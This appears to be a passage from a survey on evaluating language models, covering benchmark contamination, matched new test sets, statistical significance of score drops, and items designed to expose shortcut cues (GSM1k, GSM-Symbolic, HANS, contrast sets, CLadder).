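Researchers can also turn an old problem into a template and fill it with new names and numbers. This gives the weakest protection, because a model that has memorized the solution steps can reuse them. But the reasoning stays the same, so there should be less doubt about whether the new problems are harder.

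### A matched set of new problems

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems matched to GSM8K. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems and then wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps, without help from a language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then dropped 170 to bring the sizes of the answers into line with GSM8K's.

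In a test of how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K, people who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked the odd one out 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. They consider it less likely that the leading developers had cleaned their training data more carefully, because Mistral's largest model was the only one from that company without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are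 right, a model that shows no drop may still have been trained on the original test.

They also looked for more direct signs of memory. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text that it has trained on, so they calculated, for each model, the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test questions:

(1 ÷ c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters, and each xᵢ is a token, a piece of text that the model reads. Dividing by c allows comparison between models that split text differently. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps between the two tests, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The models with the highest and lowest values were two versions of the same Mistral model and had similar gaps. The Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, had high values and almost no gap. One of the models with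 the largest gaps had a fairly low value. Its developers had trained it with feedback on solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this feedback leaked the correct reasoning without the questions.

### How large a drop has to be

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test, so two equally hard sets will rarely produce exactly the same score. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, got 56.6% of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions right and 50.4% of the 1,205 in GSM1k, a drop of 6.2 points. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the drop is:

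√(0.566 × 0.434 ÷ 1,319 + 0.504 × 0.496 ÷ 1,205) = 0.0198, or about 2 points

The 95% confidence interval for the drop extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 2.3 to 10.1 points. It excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. With only 100 questions in each set, the same two scores would give an interval from a gain of 7.6 points to a loss of 20, which is too wide to show whether the model had done worse.

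Testing many models makes it more likely that at least one will show a "significant" difference by luck. If significant means that chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty, about one of 25 models with no real drop would show a significant difference.

### New numbers in old problems

This matters for the best-known study of this kind. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and filled each one in 50 different ways. It also included a version with an added clause that does not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 25 models tested.

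| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the problems, scores stayed close to the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more. This could be because the models partly remembered the answers, which don't depend on the names, or because the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues favoured a broader explanation, that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

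Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that each model's original score rests on only 100 questions. Allowing for that, they found a significant difference for only four of the 25 models, of which three did worse on the new versions and one did better. Two of those four results look doubtful, because Mirzadeh and colleagues list exactly the same scores on the new versions for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b as for the instruction-tuned variants of those models, which may be a copying error. When Ivanova and colleagues tested one model from each of seven families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

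In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions. They still defend their own test, which checks whether the 50 scores on new versions centre on the original score and treats that score as if it were exact.

Ivanova and colleagues' method has the opposite fault, because it ignores that both sets come from the same templates. A problem that is easy in the original is usually easy in its variants too, so some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, allowed for this by giving each template its own difficulty. They retested 20 of the open models and found significant changes in eight.

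Ivanova and colleagues then considered the size of the numbers. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues use as an example, the original problem involves 62 toys, but the new versions draw the total from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues used Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's accuracy on plain additions to estimate how often it would get all three sums in the problem right. The estimates were 82.1% with the new numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the originals. The 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

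Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers were larger across the whole set of variants. After they adjusted for this, the change remained significant in four of the 20 models. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the new problems but made mistakes in the calculations. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was patterns learnt in training. All 20 models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

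### Clauses that change nothing

Models did worse when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to maths problems, and neither sampling error nor harder sums can explain the drop. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop on these problems was significant for every model. Llama3-8B did no better after seeing eight solved problems that each contained such a clause.

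The models may have assumed that nobody would mention the small kiwis without a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 attempt to test this. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable solver might take each clause into account, and classed only 117 as irrelevant. Over all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117, it fell by between 0 and 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

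GPT-4o was the same version that had done badly in 2024, so the better result on the 117 questions reflects the choice of clauses, not progress in the models. But the filter may have been too generous, because a clause that misleads language models could also mislead the one judging it, which would remove the hardest questions from the test. A second model approved 36% of the clauses and often disagreed with the first, though the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Some of the original errors are also hard to explain as reasonable readings. One problem was to find the current cost of some school supplies from their current prices. It also included the fact that prices had been 10% lower last year, and OpenAI's o1-preview subtracted 10% from the total.

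By spring 2026, changing the numbers in school arithmetic problems or adding plainly irrelevant clauses did not measurably lower the strongest models' scores. Adding clauses that a reader could consider either relevant or irrelevant still lowered them.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, kept the arithmetic easy by using small numbers. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions of the problem, with no more than seven brothers or sisters, and tested each model on each version at least 30 times.

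A 2023 release of GPT-4 answered one version of the question correctly almost every time and another almost never. With 30 trials, the standard error of a score is at most 9 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap that large. Three control questions described the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original question did well on these, so they could read the sentence and add the numbers.

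Small numbers make it easier to be right by accident. With two sisters and four brothers, the correct answer is 3, but a model that wrongly subtracts one from the number of brothers also gets 3. Nezhurina and colleagues read the weaker models' responses and corrected the scores where wrong reasoning had led to the right number.

Nezhurina and colleagues also tested models trained to write out long reasoning traces, using a similar puzzle about friends. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, got 59% right, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a test of much harder mathematics. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output got 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the puzzle. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little between versions and averaged over 70% on the puzzle and two harder ones. The researchers could not rule out contamination as the reason for these two models' results. They acknowledge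 that their puzzles come from only a handful of templates, so the results show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

Nezhurina and colleagues published the original puzzle in May 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved it almost perfectly and did equally well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy fell sharply on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. In their last experiment, the researchers tested whether contamination could produce this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100% on most versions of the original puzzle and of the Bob puzzle, but stayed low on the one with both. Contamination can therefore produce the pattern, although the puzzle had only about a month to get into Claude's training data.

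### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Private code is another source of unseen problems. In *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026) asked four models from 2025 to write tests for two database programs. LevelDB is open source, so the models had almost certainly trained on it. SAP HANA is commercial, and its code is not public. The researchers measured the quality of the tests by their mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests catch.

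All four models scored 100% on LevelDB when given only the source code. The complete test suite written by LevelDB's human developers scored 53%. On SAP HANA, the best model, GPT-5, scored 10%, and 25% when it also received the files the code depends on. A reduced set of human-written tests scored 30%.

Bekmyradov and colleagues attribute the contrast to memorization, and show a generated LevelDB test that is nearly a copy of the original. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only reproduced the human tests would have scored about 53%. The two programs also differ in size, since the part of SAP HANA that the researchers tested has over three times as many lines of code as LevelDB. The researchers ran each experiment only twice. GPT-5 improved when it was given the extra files, which suggests that part of the gap came from missing information that a programmer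 new to the project would also have needed.

### Changing only the wording

If a model recognises a question by its exact words, a paraphrase should lower its score. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on paraphrases and other changes that leave the right answer the same. The table shows how many points two commercial models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

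| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra symbols before and after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5's scores on these tests barely fell when the questions were paraphrased, so they can't depend much on exact wording. The model might still have memorized the content of a question and its answer. GPT-5's scores fell more, but it was running with its reasoning set to the minimum. Both drops may be underestimates, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and could have made some questions clearer.

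Typing errors lowered scores the most, but they are poor evidence of memorization because they also make a question harder to read. The table probably overstates the losses from these and other changes, because each figure uses the most harmful change of its type on each test, and the worst of several results tends to be partly due to chance. Even so, small changes can affect comparisons between models. A single type of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

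### What new items leave open

A model can't answer a new problem by remembering that problem. Phi-2 solved half of GSM1k, so even a model with a clear gap between its scores on old and new problems was doing more than recalling answers. But it may have relied on cues that the new problems share with the old ones. Llama 3.1 8B solved the puzzle about Bob after training only on puzzles about Alice, but failed when both names appeared. Brown and colleagues' fine-tuned video model improved on questions about new rooms even without seeing the videos.

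Matching a new test to the old one makes this problem worse. GSM1k was written using GSM8K examples as a guide, and people could barely tell the two sets apart. If the wording of GSM8K problems often reveals which operation to use, the wording in GSM1k probably does too. Problems written without those cues would better test whether a model relies on them, but a lower score might only mean that the problems were harder.

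## Setting the cue against the right answer

A model that relies on a cue can still do well on new problems if they contain the same cue. To test for a particular cue, researchers can write items on which it points to a wrong answer. A model that relies on the cue should give that particular wrong answer.

### Four kinds of item

Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions, and a tester suspects that a model answers "yes" whenever a certain cue is present and "no" otherwise. Crossing the cue with the right answer gives four kinds of item:

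| | Right answer is yes | Right answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue present** | Inference predicts yes, shortcut predicts yes | Inference predicts no, shortcut predicts yes |
| **Cue absent** | Inference predicts yes, shortcut predicts no | Inference predicts no, shortcut predicts no |

Most tests have few items in the top right and bottom left cells, because a cue by definition usually agrees with the answer, so the tester has to write more items for those cells. The top right cell gives the clearest evidence. In the bottom row, where the cue is absent, a model may switch to another shortcut, which makes its answers harder to predict.

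Failures in the top right cell don't show on their own that a model relies on the cue. A model that says "yes" to everything would fail there too, and a model that is bad at the task should make mistakes in every cell. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) therefore compares how often a text classifier gives the cue's answer when the cue is present but misleading with how often it gives that answer when the cue is absent. Under this test, the cue is suspect only if the first rate is higher.

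### Three rules for spotting entailment

The best-known test of this kind is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built for natural language inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI were judging entailment by how much the two sentences overlap, and named three rules the models might be using. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

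The table gives an example of each rule going wrong, and the accuracy of BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best at this task.

| Rule: a premise entails... | Example where the rule is wrong | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
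| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Three older systems scored between 1% and 11% where the rules were wrong. The split shows that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, although its 55% average over the six groups looks like guessing. HANS covers only the top row of the two-by-two table, because every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise. The evidence for the bottom row is BERT's 84% score on MultiNLI, which it could not have reached by always answering "entailment".

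The training data did little to discourage these rules. Of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it. Always following the rule would therefore cause a model to get fewer than 0.1% of the training pairs wrong. About half of those 261 pairs have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them by learning a second rule about negation.

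McCoy and colleagues also tested people to check whether the items were too hard. Online workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, so their errors did not lean towards "entailment". These figures leave out more than half of the workers, whom the researchers excluded for failing simple checks. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT scored almost 100% in all six groups after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data. To find out whether it had merely memorised the templates, they retrained it with some types of sentence left out. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", it went from 0% to 100% without seeing any in training. On entailed passives it went from 100% to 0%, probably because its training data still included many passives that were not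 entailed. BERT's original failure therefore mostly reflected what it had learned from MultiNLI, and was a poor guide to what it could learn.

Models trained on the same data can learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI items, but their scores on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. A HANS result from a single training run may therefore depend heavily on chance.

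### Later models on HANS

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested larger language models on HANS items without fine-tuning them. Each cell below gives the accuracy on items where the rule is right, then on items where it is wrong.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97%, 100% | 96%, 74% | 97%, 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81%, 98% | 89%, 49% | 78%, 47% |
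| GPT-3.5 | 70%, 84% | 59%, 58% | 68%, 40% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67%, 41% | 62%, 54% | 78%, 35% |
| Llama 2 70B, with three solved examples | 100%, 4% | 100%, 3% | 100%, 2% |

GPT-4 no longer relied on word overlap, though it still made more mistakes on items where the other two rules gave the wrong answer. Telling it to reason step by step raised its score on the misleading constituent items from 80% to 94%, but lowered it on the misleading subsequence items from 74% to 61%.

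The Llama 2 results show how easily a shortcut can appear. The three solved examples, which came from MultiNLI, left the model's score on ordinary MultiNLI items at about 58% but made it answer "entailment" almost every time on HANS. Solved examples don't always have this effect. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction training did poorly on HANS until they were given at least one solved example. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models of their own and found almost no HANS items in the training data, so contamination is unlikely to have raised those two models' scores.

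Very small models still do badly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% on HANS for Google's Gemma 3 1B. Guessing and following the shortcut rules would both give about 50%, so it's unclear from that average which the model was doing.

### Contrast pairs

A tester can edit an existing item just enough to change the right answer, instead of building a new test around one cue. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In one of them, a model sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence about them is true. A true sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face becomes false if "dogs" is changed to "cats" or "two" to "three". Experts on each dataset wrote the edits without checking which ones would fool a model.

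Gardner and colleagues gave credit only when a model got the original and all its edited versions right. If a yes-or-no question has one edited version with the opposite answer, a model that ignores the edited words answers both the same way and gets exactly one right. Scoring each item separately would give that model 50%, but scoring the pair together gives it zero. A model that guessed independently each time would get both right 25% of the time.

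| Task | Original items | Edited items | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does this passage support a "yes"? | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is this sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does this phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The last column isn't comparable between tasks, because some tasks have several edits for each original and others have only one. The edits did not make the items much harder for people. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, using edits that other members of the team had written, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

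The phrase task produced the clearest failure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The model scored 17.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing independently between two plausible choices for each sentence. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the model nearly always relied on whether "demanded" or "talks" was more likely to be followed by "with", regardless of the words after "with".

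The film reviews are a weaker test. In the published example, the edit turns a comedy that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience into one that succeeds, and changes several other judgements too. A model that only counted positive and negative words would probably get both versions right, because a contrast pair controls only for cues that the edit leaves unchanged. Gardner and colleagues accept that a good result can't confirm a model makes the right distinctions everywhere, since nobody can write every possible edit.

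### Photographs with opposite truths

The two items in a pair can also share the same question and differ only in the evidence. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 48 pairs of photographs, each pair with a claim that one object is to the left or right of another. The claim is true of only one photograph in the pair.

When Ma and colleagues replaced the photographs with a plain grey image, the five models that followed the answer format scored exactly 50% and never got both members of a pair right. The two requests in each pair were now identical, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same request had to be right about one photograph and wrong about the other. In the blind tests described earlier, cues in the questions could raise a model's score by an unknown amount. Here the question is the same for both photographs, so no cue in its wording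 can help, even one that nobody has noticed.

The same arithmetic shows how often a model gave one answer to both photographs when it could see them. Each pair with the same answer twice contributes one right answer out of two, so:

share of pairs with the same answer twice = 2 × (accuracy − share of pairs with both right)

| Model | Accuracy | Both right | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.7% | 72.9% | 26% |
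| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.5% | 67.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.7% | 65.1% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 35.4% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 76% |

On most pairs, GPT-4o's answer didn't change with the photograph, even though its accuracy of 66% looks moderately good. These are small or older models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

### Changing the rules

Habit can also act as a cue. A model that has seen the alphabet many times may continue a sequence of letters correctly without working out the rule behind it. If the tester changes the order of the alphabet, the habit leads to a wrong answer.

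Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 beat people on three tests of analogy and came close on a fourth. One test used problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave GPT-3 and later GPT models the same kind of problem with altered alphabets. For example, if e and m trade places, the middle of the alphabet runs i, j, k, l, e, n. The string ijkl should then change to ijke, but the usual alphabet would give ijkm. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

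Lewis and Mitchell also used alphabets made of symbols such as % and &. These symbols have no familiar order that could mislead or help the model, so a failure on them can't be due to the model following the ordinary alphabet.

Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the altered problems require a model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, and that language models were bad at counting. They showed that GPT-4 could solve such problems when it could write and run code. If counting is a separate skill, the failures are weak evidence about analogy. But people solved the problems without a computer, and finding the next item in a given order is arguably part of the task. Mitchell also reports a similar pattern on most of the variants that she and Lewis made of two other tests, which used grids of digits and short stories and did not involve positions in an alphabet. The dispute remains open,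 and Mitchell still presents the results in her 2025 essay as evidence that the models' use of analogy was not robust.

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, applied the same idea to eleven tasks, including chess with some pieces' starting positions swapped and arithmetic in unusual number bases. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance under the changed rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones.

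Such a drop may mean that the model relies on the familiar rule, or only that an unfamiliar rule is harder to apply, even for someone who understands it. The errors can help to distinguish these causes. In base 9, 45 + 36 is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. A model that answers 81 has probably added in base 10, while one that answers 72 has probably tried to use base 9 and forgotten to carry.

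More recent work has moved towards open questions, where results are harder to interpret. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6%, as graded by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. Some answers drifted from the imagined premise. But the questions have no single right answer and no unaltered version for comparison, so it's unclear from the score how much of the shortfall came from habit.

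### A cue nobody had thought of

All of these designs depend on somebody suspecting the right cue. The studies of infants and puppets that Mitchell describes show how easily researchers can miss one. The team that reported in 2007 that infants prefer helpers had looked for simpler explanations. They ran control experiments to check whether infants just liked upward movement, or reacted differently to objects that did not seem alive. They found no clear preference in either case, but they had overlooked the climber's bounce in the helping scenes.

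In 2012 the second team crossed the bouncing with the helping:

| Scenes with bouncing | Prediction if infants prefer helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Infants' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping only | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| Hindering only | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| Both | Helper | No preference | No preference |

The original experiment corresponds to the first row, where the explanations agree. The results in the other two rows favour the bouncing explanation. The first team objected that the new scenes obscured the climber's goal, which could explain the result in the last row, but not why infants chose the hinderer in the second. The 37-laboratory replication found no significant preference for the helper, so the effect whose cause the two teams disputed for years may never have been reliable.

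Ravuru and Srivastava have tried to automate the search for cues. Their system prompts a language model with unlabelled training examples to propose surface patterns, each written as short code that can check any text for it. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing their meaning, and the system measures whether the classifier becomes less likely to choose the associated label.

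This last step matters because a classifier may ignore a cue that is present in its training data. On MultiNLI, the system found ten patterns, including versions of two that researchers already knew about, word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. When the task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, the system found patterns in the data but no sign that the classifiers used them.

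The search covers far more candidates than a person would think of, but only patterns that a language model proposes and a line of code can detect. A second language model checks that the edits preserve the sentence's meaning. If it misses a change in meaning, the classifier may be right to change its answer.

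## A worked case: questions about cause and effect

CLadder is a widely used test of whether language models can reason about cause and effect. The strongest models now answer more than 90% of its questions correctly. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues ran several kinds of control on the test and concluded that the models had most likely learned surface patterns from published CLadder questions. Their experiments expose serious flaws in the test but are less convincing about how the models get their scores, and some results in their appendix count against their conclusion.

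### How CLadder makes its questions

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023, a program that writes yes-or-no questions from formal models of cause and effect. Each model has a set of probabilities and a causal graph showing which variables directly affect others. The program describes the model in English and works out the right answer to each question. Its ten types of question cover what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if something had been different.

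He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, give an example set in an imaginary world. Poverty affects both whether people like spicy food and whether they catch cholera, but nobody has measured it. People's water company affects whether they like spicy food, and liking spicy food affects cholera. There are no other effects. The calculation uses four probabilities:

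| | Local water company | Other water company |
|---|---|---|
| Catches cholera | 64% | 66% |
| Likes spicy food | 50% | 45% |

Suppose the question is whether liking spicy food makes cholera less likely. Comparing people who like it with people who don't can't settle this, because poverty is a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The water company offers a way round the problem, since it can affect cholera only by changing how many people like spicy food. Switching to the other company lowers that share by 5 points and raises cholera by 2 points, so:

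effect of liking spicy food = (0.66 − 0.64) ÷ (0.45 − 0.50) = −0.4

The effect is negative, so the answer is yes. A real water company could spread cholera through its water, but the question rules this out, so knowing about the disease doesn't help.

The program can write new questions on demand, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Jin and colleagues also replaced the nouns with nonsense words, which hardly changed the scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues used word counts to look for cues in many tests and found CLadder among the least affected. More than 20 later studies of language models have used its data.

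*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) provides some earlier evidence of weakness. It reports that accuracy fell by about 20% on the harder of two kinds of altered CLadder questions. But accuracy may have fallen only because the altered questions were harder than the originals.

### Patterns left by the generator

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and looked for ways to answer them without the intended calculation. Many questions about the average effect of an intervention give the probability of an outcome without the intervention, then the probability with it, and ask whether the intervention makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to answer correctly, even when the question contains seven numbers.

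Comparing the two numbers is a legitimate method when there is no confounder, because the difference between them is then the effect. A person trained in statistics would do the same subtraction. The comparison gives the wrong answer on questions like the one about cholera, where the first two numbers are 64% and 66%. Such questions must be rare in the new set, or the comparison would fail more often.

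The researchers then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it only surface features, such as the length of the question, its first, second and last probabilities, how these compared in size, and whether it contained words such as "increase" or "not". The forest got 87% right on questions it had not been trained on.

Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models that had probably not seen CLadder before. All four improved, from initial scores between 52% and 64% to above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The researchers think the models learned surface features, partly because large and small ones improved at about the same rate. But training might also have taught them the right calculations.

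These experiments show that a model could learn CLadder's patterns, but not that the leading models have done so. The appendix lists accuracy for each type of question, which gives some evidence on whether they have. The table below compares the forest with OLMo 3.1 32B (one of the four open models) before fine-tuning, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both when it answered immediately and when it first reasoned at medium length.

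| Type of question | Random forest | OLMo 3.1 32B | GPT-5.5, at once | GPT-5.5, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who received it | 99.0% | 47.5% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 53.2% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 50.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
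| All ten types | 86.8% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

OLMo did as well as the forest on questions about average effects, although it was near chance on several other types. A model can therefore compare the two numbers without having trained on CLadder.

Collider bias is when two unrelated things that both affect a third seem connected because we look only at cases where the third is present. CLadder asks whether one of the two affects the other, and the answer is always no. When it asks whether one does *not* affect the other, the answer is always yes. This is the simplest pattern in the test, and a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should get nearly all of these questions right. GPT-5.5 got 57% without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 got 59% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 70%.

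Deterministic counterfactuals use rules instead of probabilities. In one example, the rule is that blowing out a candle that has wax makes a room dark, and the question is whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown out the candle. The forest did no better than chance on this type, while the three GPT models scored between 89% and 94% with reasoning. The patterns that Clarke and colleagues found can't explain those scores, though the GPT models may have been using some pattern that the forest's features don't capture.

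Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. The model had presumably seen the same training data with and without reasoning, so contamination alone does not explain the gain. A model could use reasoning to apply a memorised pattern more carefully, but that explanation is less plausible for the deterministic counterfactuals, where the gain was 24 points.

### Removing the graph and the numbers

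Clarke and colleagues next removed parts of the questions, as in the partial-input tests described earlier. Each question opens with some background and a description of the causal graph. Removing either or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues argue that without the graph there is no unique answer to calculate, so a model that reasoned formally should have done much worse.

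This expectation is too strong for many questions. About a quarter of the set asks only about correlations or overall probabilities, which depend on the numbers and not on the graph. For the rest, a model without a graph may assume there is no confounder and compare the two groups. That is a sensible default when the question says nothing else, and it usually gives the right answer in CLadder. The small drop shows that CLadder rarely tests whether a model can use a graph, though a model might still use one when the question provides it.

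The researchers then removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% they expected from a model with too little information. But 50% is too low an expectation when only one number is missing. Suppose the question says that 80% of treated patients recover but omits the figure for untreated patients. If the missing figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, it is below 80% four times out of five. Someone who always guesses this way will be right 75% of the time on average.

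That argument doesn't apply when all the numbers are gone. Questions on collider bias and deterministic counterfactuals can be answered without probabilities, but they make up only 14% of the set. A model that got them all right and guessed on the others would score 57%, below the models' actual 61% to 71%. Some of the difference may come from general knowledge, since many of the stories are about familiar things. A person forced to say yes or no would also guess from what usually happens.

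A model that guesses this way when numbers are missing may still calculate when it has them. Results in the appendix partly test this for GPT-5.5. In the published "easy" questions, each cause usually pushes its outcome in the same direction, while the "hard" questions reverse those directions. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% on the easy questions and 94.5% on the hard ones, so it can't have relied much on the usual direction. It also scored 94.7% on the newly generated questions, so there is no sign that it had memorised the published ones.

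### Deleting single words

Clarke and colleagues also deleted one token at a time from questions about overall probabilities and asked GPT-5.2 each version 100 times. It answered one question correctly every time, but it was almost never right after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other things, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

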